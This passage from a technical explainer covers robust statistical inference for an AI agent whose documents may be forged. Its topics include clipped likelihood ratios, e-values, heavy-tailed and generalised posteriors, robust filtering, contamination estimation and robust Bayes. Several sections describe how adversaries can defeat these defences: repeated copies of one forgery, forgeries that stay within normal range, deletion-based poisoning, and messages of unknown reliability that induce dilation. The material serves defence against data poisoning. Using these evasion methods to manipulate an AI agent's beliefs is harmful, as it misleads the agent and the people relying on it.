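Huber's theorem assumes a known ε, two precise hypotheses and independent observations. An agent that reads documents one after another also needs to decide when to stop. Huber studied sequential tests, which stop when the product of clipped ratios becomes high or low enough, but he did not show how to set these stopping thresholds for a chosen error rate. An adversary may also adapt later forgeries to what the agent has already read.

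Saha and Ramdas do this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is false. An ordinary likelihood ratio is an e-value when the source is honest, by Turing's result. It stops being one when observations are forged, so the ratio must be clipped to restore the bound. The expected clipped ratio is exactly 1 against the worst adversary and at most 1 against any other.

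If the claim is false, the chance that the running product ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. An agent can check the product after every document, accept the claim when the product reaches 100, and still have at most a 1% chance of accepting a false claim. If the claim is true, the product grows exponentially, at the highest rate that any such test can guarantee. In the normal example with 1% contamination, that rate is 0.42 nats per observation, as listed in the table.

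The adversary in this result can see all earlier observations when choosing how to distort the next one. But the distribution of each new observation, given the earlier ones, must be within ε of the honest distribution. The result therefore doesn't cover a run of observations that are all certain to be forged. For example, if someone posts ten copies of a forged document in a row, and the agent counts each one as a new observation with a ratio of 4.9, the product rises by a factor of about seven million.

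Saha and Ramdas also allow composite hypotheses, which contain more than one distribution. Suppose the claim is that the mean is at least 1 and the alternative is that it is at most 0. The hardest pair to tell apart is N(1,1) and N(0,1), and the caps calculated above still apply. Where no such pair exists, the test estimates the most plausible version of the claim from past observations, using a robust estimator such as the median. It then compares that version with the closest version of the alternative and clips the ratio. The limit on false acceptance still holds, but proving that the test approaches the best possible speed as ε shrinks requires further assumptions, such as that the estimates converge.

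In simulations with normal data, Saha and Ramdas drew 1% of the observations from a distribution with very heavy tails. Their robust tests gained no evidence for a false claim, while the ordinary tests fluctuated wildly. Evidence from the robust tests grew at almost the same rate for a single alternative as for a composite one. The contamination was random noise, though, so the simulations illustrate protection against gross errors better than protection against an adversary, for which the evidence is the proof.

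### Testing without a second hypothesis

A minimax test prepares for the hardest case and gains little if the real case is easier. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, remove the need for a precise second hypothesis. They test whether observations come from within ε of a known distribution P with d possible outcomes, and the alternative is simply that they don't. The test estimates the actual distribution U from past observations and multiplies the ratios Uᵢ/Pᵢ for each new outcome i, clipped between limits a and b. These satisfy

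- Σ max(0, Uᵢ − bPᵢ) = bε
- Σ max(0, aPᵢ − Uᵢ) = aε

Good's loaded die shows how the limits work. The fair die is P, the loaded one shows a six one time in three, and ε is 0.05. Once the test has adapted to the die's behavior, a six multiplies the evidence by 1.54 and any other face by 0.85, compared with 2 and 0.8 if the agent allows for no contamination. Evidence against a fair die then grows by an average of 0.036 nats per roll instead of 0.082, so reaching 100:1 takes about 128 rolls instead of 56.

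For very small α, the expected number of observations is about log(1/α)/Γ, where Γ is the average gain of a test designed using the true distribution. No test with the same error rate can do better. When the true distribution is just outside the tolerance, Γ is close to zero, and a companion test needs on the order of log log(1/Γ)/Γ observations. Averaging the two tests gives both guarantees. These rates assume independent observations from a fixed distribution.

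Learning the distribution loses some evidence, and Saha and Ramdas bound the loss after n observations by the logarithm of the binomial coefficient C(n + d − 1, d − 1). For the die, the bound is nearly 20 nats after 128 rolls, more than four times the evidence that the agent needs. The bound guarantees an average of 4.6 nats only after about 950 rolls. The actual loss may be smaller, but a method with this guarantee suits a stream of thousands of tool outputs better than a dozen web pages.

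### How many observations robust testing needs

The number of observations needed for a reliable decision is inversely proportional, up to a constant factor, to the squared Hellinger distance between the least favourable distributions. This squared distance is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all outcomes, where p and q are the two probabilities of an outcome. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that contamination raises the required number by at most a constant factor if ε is no more than a ninth of the squared distance between the original hypotheses. In the normal example, this condition holds for contamination of up to 2.6%, which fits the small increases in the table.

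A robust rule can lose far more information when the evidence depends on a rare, decisive sign. In a version of the main example, 0.2% of observations carry a mark if the claim is true, and none do if it is false. The other two possible outcomes have probabilities of 49% and 50.8% if the claim is true, and 50% each if it is false. On clean data, the mark provides almost all the information. But an adversary who can alter 0.1% of the observations can remove half the marks if the claim is true, or plant the same number if it is false. The mark then appears in 0.1% of observations either way and provides no evidence about the claim.

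One divided by the squared Hellinger distance is about 480 on clean data, 2,900 with 0.05% contamination and 15,600 with 0.1%. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that, in examples of this type with smaller and smaller ε, a change in ε that is tiny even relative to ε can raise the required number from close to 1/ε to 1/ε². The increase cannot be more than quadratic, because the required number always lies between the order of 1/TV and 1/TV² when ε is at most a quarter of TV.

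An agent that knows only a range for ε should build its test for the top of the range. That test is minimax over the whole range, but it can require many more observations than necessary if the true value is lower. Underestimating ε can be worse. In the tell-tale example, a test built for slightly too little contamination still counts each mark as weak evidence for the claim. The adversary plants enough marks to outweigh all the other evidence, so the probability that the test accepts a false claim approaches 1 as more data come in.

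The normal example tolerates much more forgery. A test with the 1% cap of 1.58 nats still moves towards the truth, on average, until forged observations make up about 21.6% of the data. Its evidence is spread over many ordinary observations, and each of them can offset part of a forged one. An agent that relies on one rare and decisive kind of document doesn't have these ordinary observations to offset a forgery, so a small error in its guess about forgery can reverse its conclusion.

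## Can a Bayesian discount outlying evidence and still follow Bayes' rule?

Huber's clipped ratio is the ordinary likelihood ratio of the least favourable pair of distributions, so an agent that uses it to compare two hypotheses still follows Bayes' rule, with a pessimistic model of its source. With three hypotheses, the clipped ratios can be inconsistent with any single set of posterior probabilities. Suppose the mean of a normal source is 0, 1 or 2, up to 1% of observations may be forged, and the agent observes 10. Huber's formula caps the ratios for 1 against 0 and for 2 against 1 at 4.9 each, which together imply a ratio of about 24 for 2 against 0. But the cap for comparing 2 with 0 directly is about 19.

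An agent that wants one posterior over many possible values needs another way to limit outlying evidence. It can assume the source occasionally produces outliers and apply Bayes' rule as usual, or it can keep its model of the source and change the update rule.

### A source with heavy tails

Take an unknown quantity θ with prior N(0,1) and one observation x, whose error is also N(0,1). The prior and the observation are equally precise, so the posterior mean is x/2, which grows without limit. Now suppose the error has a Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + u²)) at distance u from zero. This curve is bell-shaped like the normal one, but its tails are much heavier. The posterior becomes

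p(θ | x) ∝ exp(−θ²/2) / (1 + (x − θ)²)

Numerical integration gives these posterior means:

| Observation x | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal error | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 50.00 |
| Cauchy error | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

With Cauchy error, the posterior mean never gets much above 0.75, and for large x it is about 2/x. The agent follows Bayes' rule exactly in both rows.

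The likelihood ratio for θ = 1 against θ = 0 shows the same pattern. An observation of 10 gives a ratio of about 13,000 with normal error but only 1.2 with Cauchy error. The Cauchy ratio peaks at 2.6, for an observation of about 1.6, and then falls back towards 1 as the observation grows, so a Cauchy likelihood acts like a redescending estimator. Huber's clipped ratio instead stays at its cap.

### Which source gives way

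An observation of 10 contradicts a prior centred on 0, so at least one of them must be badly off. If both distributions are normal with unit variance, setting θ to either 0 or 10 lowers the log-probability by 50 nats compared with a perfect fit. Setting it to 5 lowers the log-probability by only 25 nats, half from the prior and half from the observation, so the posterior peaks at 5. In their review *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) call such a compromise unrealistic when the posterior conflicts with both sources.

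With Cauchy error, a miss of 10 lowers the log-likelihood by only 4.6 nats, so a large error in the observation is far more probable than one in the prior. If the prior is Cauchy and the error is normal, the prior is more likely to be wrong, and the posterior mean is 9.80. If both are Cauchy, the posterior has two equal peaks, near 0.1 and 9.9, each almost seven times as high as the density at 5, so the agent remains undecided about which source is wrong.

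*Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces this idea to Bruno de Finetti, who first observed the behaviour in 1961. Dennis Lindley described it in 1968 and suggested using heavy-tailed distributions. In 1973 Philip Dawid proved conditions under which the posterior rejects an outlier completely if it lies far enough away. O'Hagan later gave conditions that are easier to check, and introduced a measure of tail weight called credence. A distribution whose tails fall like 1/|x|ᶜ has credence c. The Cauchy distribution has credence 2, a t distribution with d degrees of freedom has credence d + 1, and a normal distribution has infinite credence. When two sources conflict strongly enough, the posterior discounts the one with lower credence.

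The credences of independent observations add up when the observations agree with each other. If the prior is a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has credence 5, the posterior stays with the prior after two distant Cauchy observations but moves to the observations after three. With a normal prior, the posterior discounts any fixed number of such observations if they are far enough away, but at a moderate distance one more observation can shift it abruptly. In the example with prior N(0,1), eleven independent observations of 10 leave only about a 20% probability that θ is above 7.5, and a twelfth raises it to about 85%. A dozen copies of one forgery have the same effect if the agent takes them for independent reports.

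An agent also can't fully reject an outlier when it is estimating the size of a source's errors. Suppose these errors are Cauchy and the agent's prior for their scale is exponential with mean 1. As a single observation becomes more extreme, the posterior density approaches the prior density multiplied by the scale and renormalized, according to a formula Andrade and O'Hagan derive, so the expected scale rises from 1 toward 2. The effect is bounded, but one forged reading can permanently double the agent's estimate of how noisy its source is.

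These results cover fairly simple models. O'Hagan and Pericchi concluded in 2012 that fifty years of theory had not begun to address models as complex as those in routine practical use.

### Changing the update

A generalised posterior replaces the likelihood with a loss function ρ, which measures how badly an observation fits a value of θ:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−η[ρ(x₁, θ) + … + ρ(xₙ, θ)])

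The learning rate η sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior. If ρ is the negative log-likelihood and η is 1, the update is Bayes' rule.

Three common changes have very different effects on an outlier. Tempering keeps the log-likelihood and lowers η. A second option is to use Huber's loss, and a third is the density-power loss, which for a model p with parameter θ is

ρ(x, θ) = −((1 + γ)/γ) p(x | θ)^γ + ∫ p(y | θ)^(1+γ) dy

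where γ > 0 controls the discount. In a model with a normal error, the integral does not depend on the mean, and the loss multiplies an observation's usual pull by p(x | θ)^γ, up to a constant. Observations that are improbable under the model therefore pull less. The table compares the pulls for normal data with a standard deviation of 1, with the density-power weight scaled to 1 at the centre.

| Update | Pull at distance 1 | At distance 3 | At distance 10 |
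|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, normal error | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Tempering, η = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Huber's loss, threshold 1.345 | 1 | 1.345 | 1.345 |
| Density power, γ = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.32 | almost 0 |
| Bayes' rule, Cauchy error | 1 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

Tempering reduces the influence of honest and forged readings by the same factor, so it doesn't protect against a sufficiently extreme forgery. In the example of five thermometers with one forged reading of 1,000 degrees, lowering η under a flat prior widens the posterior but leaves it centred on the mean of 208 degrees.

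Some generalised posteriors are ordinary posteriors under a different assumption about the source. Normalising the exponential of minus Huber's loss gives the density of a distribution with a normal centre and exponential tails. Applying Bayes' rule with that density as the likelihood gives the Huber posterior with η = 1. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* finds another example in a method that raises each observation's likelihood to an unknown power, gives the powers a gamma prior, and averages over them. For normal data this produces a Cauchy-type likelihood, and with one setting of the prior it behaves exactly like a Cauchy model.

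No data source has the density-power loss in this example as its negative log-likelihood. The loss levels off for distant observations, so exp(−loss) approaches a positive constant and cannot be normalised into a probability distribution over x.

### The posterior influence function

The posterior influence function extends the influence function from a single estimate to a whole posterior distribution. At θ, it is the rate at which the posterior density changes when a vanishingly small share of the data moves to a point x. For η = 1 it equals

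PIF(x, θ) = n × posterior(θ) × [average loss of x − ρ(x, θ) + R(θ)]

The average is over the posterior, and R(θ) does not depend on x. So an observation raises the density at θ if it fits θ better than it fits the other values the agent considers plausible.

Under squared-error loss, the difference between the average loss and ρ(x, θ) contains the term x(θ − m), where m is the posterior mean, and this term grows without limit as x becomes more extreme. Under Huber's loss with threshold k, changing θ changes the loss of any observation by at most k times the size of that change, so an extreme x can have only a limited effect.

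*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* turns this into a general theorem. The posterior influence function is bounded over all x and θ if the loss has a lower limit, the pull is bounded and the prior density is bounded, provided one further condition holds:

- the loss is convex and grows without limit as θ moves away, as with Huber's loss, or
- the prior has a finite mean and its density times |θ| stays bounded.

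The condition on the prior is needed for redescending losses because they may penalise distant values of θ too weakly to keep the posterior well behaved. A convex loss whose pull grows without limit, as in Bayes' rule with normal errors, always gives an unbounded posterior influence function.

Even if the effect on the density at each θ is bounded, the effect on the posterior mean may not be, because small changes far from the centre can add up. The paper proves that the mean has bounded influence if the loss is non-negative with a bounded pull and the prior also has finite variance. An agent that acts on its average estimate should therefore also check that its prior has finite variance.

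The paper also defines a breakdown point for posteriors, which depends on the prior. With Huber's loss and a flat prior, the breakdown point is one half. With a normal prior, there is no breakdown point, because even an attacker who forges every observation cannot push the posterior arbitrarily far. For a prior N(0,1) and a threshold k, n forged readings pull with a total force of at most nk, while the prior pulls back in proportion to the distance from zero, so the peak of the posterior can move at most nk from zero. This limit can still be large. With a thousand forged readings and a threshold of one, it is a thousand prior standard deviations. For bounded losses such as Tukey's biweight, the paper calls the lack of a breakdown point undesirable, because it prevents catastrophic failure from showing in the posterior.

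Robust losses can also bias estimates when the data are clean but skewed. Suppose an agent estimates the rate of random events from the waiting times between them, which follow an exponential distribution. To guard against forgeries, it counts any wait longer than twice its estimate of the average as twice that estimate. Some genuine waits are that long, so the estimated rate settles about 25% too high however much data the agent collects. The paper demonstrates this kind of bias and removes it with a correction that goes back to Huber. The correction subtracts the average effect that clean data would have on the estimate at the true value, so it requires a trustworthy model of the clean data.

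### Robust filtering

The Kalman filter tracks something that changes, such as a vehicle's position, by applying Bayes' rule at every step, with normal distributions for its prediction and for the measurement error. In the thesis *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, Duran-Martin (2025) measures a forged measurement's influence by the relative entropy between the posteriors with and without the forgery. He proves that this influence is unbounded for the ordinary filter. If the prediction and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of 1, changing a measurement by d produces a relative entropy of d²/4 nats.

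His remedy multiplies the log-likelihood of a measurement y by a weight W², which depends on the distance between y and the prediction ŷ. One choice is

W² = 1 / (1 + (y − ŷ)²/c²)

where c sets how quickly the weight falls. In a Kalman filter, this is the same as dividing the measurement's error variance by W². With c = 2, a prediction of 0 and a measurement of 10, the assumed error variance rises from 1 to 26, and the posterior mean becomes 0.37 where the ordinary filter gives 5. A measurement of 100 moves it only to 0.04. The calculation takes a single pass, whereas several earlier robust filters need repeated passes for each measurement.

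Duran-Martin proves that the influence is bounded if W is bounded and shrinks fast enough to keep W² times the size of the measurement bounded. A constant weight, which amounts to tempering, fails the second condition. A weight that drops to zero beyond a threshold meets both conditions, and it discards distant measurements.

Because the weight depends on the agent's current prediction, the final belief can depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose the agent starts from N(0,1) and receives readings of 4 and 8 for a quantity that does not change. Its posterior mean is 1.07 if the 4 comes first and 1.10 if the 8 comes first. Bayes' rule with a fixed model of independent errors gives the same answer in either order. The discrepancy is small here, but someone who controls the order of an agent's documents can use it to influence the agent's final belief.

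Later work extends these bounds to other filters. *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification* (2026) proves a uniform bound for a filter that represents beliefs as a collection of possible states. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) covers several outliers in a row, in a model that also infers which of several hidden regimes is producing the data.

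### Learning how much of the data is bad

The methods above limit the damage from outliers without estimating how many there are. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, infer the contamination fraction ε together with the model, using a method they call Hölder–Bayes. It scales the model p down to (1 − ε)p, so the model has to explain only a share 1 − ε of the observations. The method needs no description of the outliers.

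With a density-power loss, the best estimate of ε for a given θ has a simple form:

ε = 1 − S/C

S is the average of p(x | θ)^γ over the data, and C is the average the model predicts for clean data. Outliers where the model puts almost no probability add almost nothing to S. If 20% of the data are such outliers, S is about 80% of C, and the estimated share of outliers is about 20%.

The posterior then gives a range of plausible values for ε, and the method flags the corresponding number of observations that fit the model worst. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, of which about 200 came from a distant cluster, it flagged 207 for inspection, with a 95% interval from 94 to 314. In a regression where 40% of the responses were shifted by six standard deviations, the average estimate of ε over 30 datasets was 0.399. Prediction error stayed near the noise level of 1, compared with 2.60 for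 Bayes' rule with normal errors and 2.32 with a heavy-tailed t distribution. The t distribution performed poorly because the outliers were consistent with each other.

Three real datasets were tested with 20% of the training responses corrupted. On two of them, removing the observations the method flagged and refitting an ordinary model worked almost as well as removing exactly the corrupted ones. On the third, of Californian house prices, the results varied greatly between splits of the data, and the method estimated that 24% of the observations were corrupted. It had evidently also flagged uncorrupted observations that a linear model fits badly.

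In the simulations without contamination, the average estimate of ε was 3.5% in one setting and 6.1% in the other, so an agent that took such an estimate literally would suspect forgery where there was none. The conclusion about the forged audit depended strongly on whether ε was 1% or one in ten thousand, so the method is better suited to finding widespread contamination than to setting ε for a rare forgery.

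### Are generalised posteriors still beliefs?

A critic can object that a generalised posterior is not the probability of anything given the evidence. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) makes the objection precise. Updating with a loss is coherent as a rule for making decisions, but the result is a belief in the usual sense only if the loss is a log-likelihood. In Bayes' rule, the probability model fixes the scale of the evidence, and the natural learning rate is 1. For any other loss, someone has to choose the learning rate, which is part of the agent's preferences.

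The choice of η can change an agent's decision. Starting from even odds, evidence worth 6.9 nats gives odds of 1,000:1 at η = 1 but only 32:1 at η = 0.5. An agent that requires odds of at least 100:1 to install a library would install it in the first case and refuse in the second.

Defenders of generalised posteriors can reply that the agent already knew its assumed likelihood was wrong. The ordinary posterior is a conditional probability only under an assumption the agent rejects, so its odds of 1,000:1 do not fairly describe the agent's uncertainty. This is a good reason to doubt the ordinary posterior, but it does not determine which learning rate to use instead.

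Statisticians have proposed many ways to choose η. As *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) describes, Lyddon and colleagues choose η so that the posterior contains as much information as a bootstrap version of it, while Syring and Martin choose η so that a 95% region contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) matches the posterior variance of one chosen quantity to its sampling variance, and notes that existing methods have different aims. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) avoids the choice by adjusting draws from the posterior afterwards so that, with enough data, they show the same uncertainty for any η.

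These methods answer the charge of arbitrariness fairly well for a large sample from a stable source. They are less convincing for an agent under attack, because they measure how much results would vary if the same source produced new data, and a forger can behave differently next time. A forger can also target the calibration itself. Hölder–Bayes sets its learning rate from the sample covariance. When each observation is a single number, the rate equals the standard deviation raised to the power γ. With γ = 0.5, a forger who inflates the standard deviation a hundredfold raises the rate tenfold, which makes the posterior more confident. Fujisawa and colleagues note that a more robust measure of spread could replace the covariance.

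A Huber or Cauchy posterior for a single location at η = 1 is an ordinary posterior for a source with heavier tails, so the objection has little force against it. The objection applies fully to tempering, the density-power loss and weights that depend on the agent's predictions. An agent that must turn its beliefs into odds is therefore better off using an explicit model of forgery if it can build one, and a generalised posterior if it knows only that its model is wrong.

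### Forgeries that look ordinary

Heavy-tailed models and robust losses both discount observations that look extreme, so a forger can avoid the discount by staying within the normal range. Suppose 20% of a large sample is forged, and every forged reading lies one standard deviation above the true centre. The mean is off by 0.20 standard deviations, Huber's estimate with threshold 1.345 by 0.23, and the median by 0.32. The robust estimates do worse than the mean here because they limit the influence of genuine readings further out but leave the forged readings at full influence.

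Estimating the contamination fraction does not help either. With γ = 0.5, the forged readings raise S almost as much as honest ones do. At the true centre, the formula gives an estimate of ε below 1% when the real share is 20%. Fujisawa and colleagues prove a bound on their method's error, but the bound is loose when the outliers resemble honest data instead of lying where the model puts little probability.

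An ordinary-looking reading can move a belief only a little, so a forger must either plant many of them or target a decision that a small shift can reverse. An attacker can also manipulate a belief without forging anything. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) shows how to steer a posterior towards a chosen target by deleting some true observations and repeating others. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) applies this approach to a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes. The analysis of the full survey recommended radon treatment for a new home, but deleting the data from seven homes, none of them in the new home's county, reversed the recommendation.

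## What can an agent conclude when it cannot settle on one prior?

The rules for discounting outliers take the agent's prior as given and treat the new observation as suspect. But the prior comes from training or from documents the agent read earlier, and someone may have tampered with either. If so, discounting whatever contradicts the prior protects the false belief that the tampering introduced.

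Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single prior with a set of priors, applies Bayes' rule to each, and reports how much the conclusions vary. James Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) adopts Berger's standard that a good answer should be about the same for any reasonable model and prior. *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (Sivaganesan, 1993) credits Good with the idea that vague prior information calls for a class of priors. It also credits Huber with the first study of contaminated priors, in 1973.

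### The range of posterior probabilities

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, consider all priors of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

Here π₀ is the base prior, q is the contamination and ε is the share of the prior that may be wrong. The formula is Huber's contamination model applied to hypotheses instead of observations. In the most cautious version, q can be any distribution.

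Let m₀ be the probability density of the data under π₀, and P₀(A | x) the base posterior probability that the unknown quantity θ lies in a set A. Let a be the likelihood of the data averaged over the part of q inside A, and b the same for the part outside. Then

P(A | x) = [(1 − ε)m₀P₀(A | x) + εa] / [(1 − ε)m₀ + ε(a + b)]

The fraction rises with a and falls with b. It is therefore lowest when all of q sits at the point outside A where the likelihood is highest. Writing L for that likelihood gives

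lowest P(A | x) = (1 − ε)m₀P₀(A | x) / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εL]

The highest value results from putting all of q at the best-fitting point inside A.

The earlier example has prior N(0,1) and one observation x with error N(0,1). Here ε is 0.1 and, for each x, A is the interval with 95% posterior probability under the base prior.

| Observation x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval A | −1.39 to 1.39 | −0.89 to 1.89 | −0.39 to 2.39 | 0.11 to 2.89 | 0.61 to 3.39 |
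| Lowest probability of A | 90% | 84% | 68% | 38% | 10% |
| Highest probability of A | 96% | 96% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

An agent with only the base prior would report 95% in every column. At x = 4, that figure depends almost entirely on the prior. The observation is 77 times as probable if θ is 4 as on average under the base prior, so moving a tenth of the prior to θ = 4 would give that value 90% of the posterior.

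An agent that assumed heavy-tailed errors would discount an observation of 4. An agent with a contaminated prior instead gives the observation full weight and doubts its prior, which is the wrong response if the 4 is forged. Berger and Berliner also study choosing the single prior in the class that makes the data most probable. When q can be any distribution, this choice raises the posterior mean at x = 4 from 2 to 3.79, so a forged observation would almost completely determine the agent's estimate.

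The method is more useful against tampering that has already happened. Suppose someone has planted a false claim that the agent now believes with log-odds of 20 nats. With that single prior, the agent needs 20 nats of contrary evidence to reach even odds. With ε = 0.1, its starting log-odds range from 2.2 to 20.1 nats, because at most 90% of the prior is certain to support the claim. Ten nats of contrary evidence then leave a range of −7.8 to 10.1 nats, or probabilities from 0.04% to 99.996%. This range shows that the agent's confidence depends on its starting prior, though it doesn't correct the false belief.

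### Acting on a range

An agent with a set of priors still has to choose an action. A common rule is to maximize worst-case expected utility. The agent finds each action's lowest expected utility over all the priors in the set, then takes the action with the highest such value.

Suppose training has left an agent 99% sure that a software library is safe. With ε = 0.1, the probability that it is safe ranges from 89.1% to 99.1%. Installing the library gains 1 if it is safe and loses 9 if it is not, so installing it is worthwhile only if that probability is above 90%. The expected gain is 0.9 under the base prior but −0.09 in the worst case, so the agent does not install it.

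The agent can also report the library as malicious, which gains 1 if the library is unsafe and loses 9 if it is safe. Suppose honest users then report problems, each report with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. After five user reports, the probability of safety lies between 20% and 77%. Both actions have a negative expected payoff in the worst case, so the agent does nothing. After ten, the range is 0.8% to 9.7%, and reporting the library has a positive expected payoff even in the worst case, so the agent can report it without settling on a prior.

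The range of probabilities widened before it narrowed, but the range of log-odds stayed 2.6 nats wide. For a claim that is either true or false, each piece of evidence multiplies both ends of the odds range by the same likelihood ratio. DeRobertis and Hartigan, in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, extend this property to quantities with many possible values. They allow any prior between a lower and an upper limit, and Bayes' rule turns this interval of priors into a similar interval of posteriors. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, warns that choosing the two limits can be very hard.

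### When the class is too large

If ε is 1, the class contains every prior. For almost any question, the lower bound is then 0 and the upper bound is 1, so the agent learns nothing. Pericchi confirms that this is the usual result with the class of all priors.

With a fixed ε, conclusions about the 95% interval can also weaken as data accumulate. With 100 observations averaging 1, the interval's lowest posterior probability across the class falls from 84% to 71%, and with 10,000 it falls to 25%. The interval shrinks, so a contaminating prior concentrated just outside it can still fit the data well, while the base prior remains spread over values that the data have ruled out. The choice of prior matters much less for a fixed range. After 100 such observations, the probability that θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 is above 99.99% for every prior in the class.

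An agent can exclude implausible priors. Sivaganesan allows only contaminated priors that keep a single peak in the same place as the base prior. In his example, the base prior is normal with variance 2, the error is N(0,1) and ε is 0.1. At x = 3, the probability of the base 95% interval ranges from 86% to 96%, whereas allowing any q would lower the bottom of that range to 55%. The restriction works well when an honest expert has described a prior imprecisely. It is less suitable after tampering, because an attacker can create a second peak at the value they want the agent to believe.

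An agent can also find out which parts of the prior most affect its conclusion. In *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996) test whether θ is at most 0, with the same base prior and error but ε = 0.2. At x = 0, allowing any q gives a range of posterior probabilities 30 percentage points wide. Fixing the prior probabilities of a central region and two tails reduces the range to 21 points. Most of the remaining width comes from the central region, and also fixing how much of that region's probability lies on each side of 0 reduces the range to 9 points. An agent could use the same analysis to decide which of its starting assumptions to check against independent records.

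For an agent that knows almost nothing in advance, Pericchi describes the class of all priors with a sharp peak, exponential tails and a given standard deviation, wherever the peak lies. Before any data arrive, the expected value of θ can be anything. But exponential tails limit how far the prior can pull the posterior mean from an observation, as in Huber's loss. With a prior standard deviation of 2 and an error of N(0,1), the posterior mean after a single observation lies within 0.71 of that observation under every prior in the class. The agent can therefore learn without settling on one prior, but its conclusion depends heavily on that observation being honest.

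Even a very large class of priors can be informative. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, uses contaminated priors with ε slightly above one half. He proves that the data are unlikely to make the true value look implausible, whatever that value is and whatever rule determines when to stop collecting data.

Walley discusses a case in which an ordinary prior fails badly. A parameter is a whole number from 0 to 100. If it is 0, the observation is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. Otherwise, the observation equals the parameter. An agent that starts with equal probabilities becomes 99% sure that the parameter equals the number it saw, even when the parameter is 0. With Walley's class of priors, the highest probability of 0 is just above one half both before and after the observation. The drawback is low power, meaning that the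 agent often fails to reject false claims.

These replies assume that the agent knows how probable the data are for each value of θ. If the model may also be slightly wrong, tiny changes to it can in some cases move the posterior almost anywhere. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, conclude that learning and robustness are partly opposed. If all the models in a class must give the observed data similar probabilities, the agent's conclusions are stable, but it cannot use the data to choose among the models. Relaxing this requirement lets the agent learn but makes its conclusions fragile.

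### Evidence that widens the range whatever it says

Suppose an agent thinks a library is exactly 50% likely to be safe. The agent then reads a post about it by an anonymous author, who calls half of all libraries safe and half unsafe. The agent has no idea whether the author is honest, lying or guessing. If the author calls this library safe, the probability that it is safe can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how the author's verdicts relate to the truth. The same is true if the author calls it unsafe, so the agent loses its precise belief whichever verdict it reads.

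This effect is called dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, illustrate it with two flips of a coin, each fair on its own but related in an unknown way. They point out that dilation conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, proved by Good and others, that free information is worth having before a decision. For example, suppose a bet pays 3 if the library is safe and loses 1 if it is not. Before reading the post, the agent expects to gain 1 from the bet. After reading either verdict, its worst-case expectation is a loss of 1, so it turns the bet down and gives up the gain it expected before reading.

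An attacker who wants an agent to do nothing could exploit this by sending messages of unknown reliability. Even irrelevant evidence can widen the agent's range of probabilities, though the effect is milder. Suppose the agent assigns 50% probability to a claim and 50% to heads on an unrelated coin flip, and treats the two as independent, but allows 10% contamination of its joint beliefs about them. The probability of the claim ranges from 45% to 55% before the agent sees the flip, and from 41% to 59% afterward, whether the coin shows heads or tails.

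The statistician Constantinos Goutis, commenting on the paper, argued that dilation reveals existing uncertainty rather than creating it. The agent never knew how the author's verdicts related to the truth, but this mattered only once a verdict arrived. Wasserman and Seidenfeld accept the point and call dilation a diagnostic for hidden indeterminacy. This suggests that the agent can remedy dilation by learning about the source. If the agent knows that the author is right at least half the time, "safe" gives a range of 50% to 100% and "unsafe" gives 0% to 50%, so the evidence again has a direction.

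Known likelihoods also help prevent dilation. In the normal example, the prior probability that θ lies between −1.39 and 1.39 ranges from 75% to 85%, and observing 0 raises and narrows this range to between 90% and 96%. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that, when the agent knows the prior probability of each of several intervals, the probability of an interval cannot dilate if some possible observation fits every value inside it better than any value outside.

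Wasserman and Seidenfeld show, however, that an agent which allows for fair coin flips can avoid dilation completely only by giving up ranges of probability. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation persists in certain robust Bayesian models even as the sample grows without limit.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have built a theory of learning with sets of probability distributions, called infra-Bayesianism. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) starts from the problem that an agent's hypotheses cannot exactly describe a world that contains the agent itself and perhaps more complex agents. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses therefore describe only some properties of the world and leave the rest open. The hypothesis "every other bit is a 0", for example,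 allows any distribution over the remaining bits. For an agent that reads documents, a hypothesis could be that three named sources are honest and all others may send anything.

The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case, as if an opponent called Murphy picked the least favourable world that the hypothesis allows. The original post now recommends Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as the introduction.

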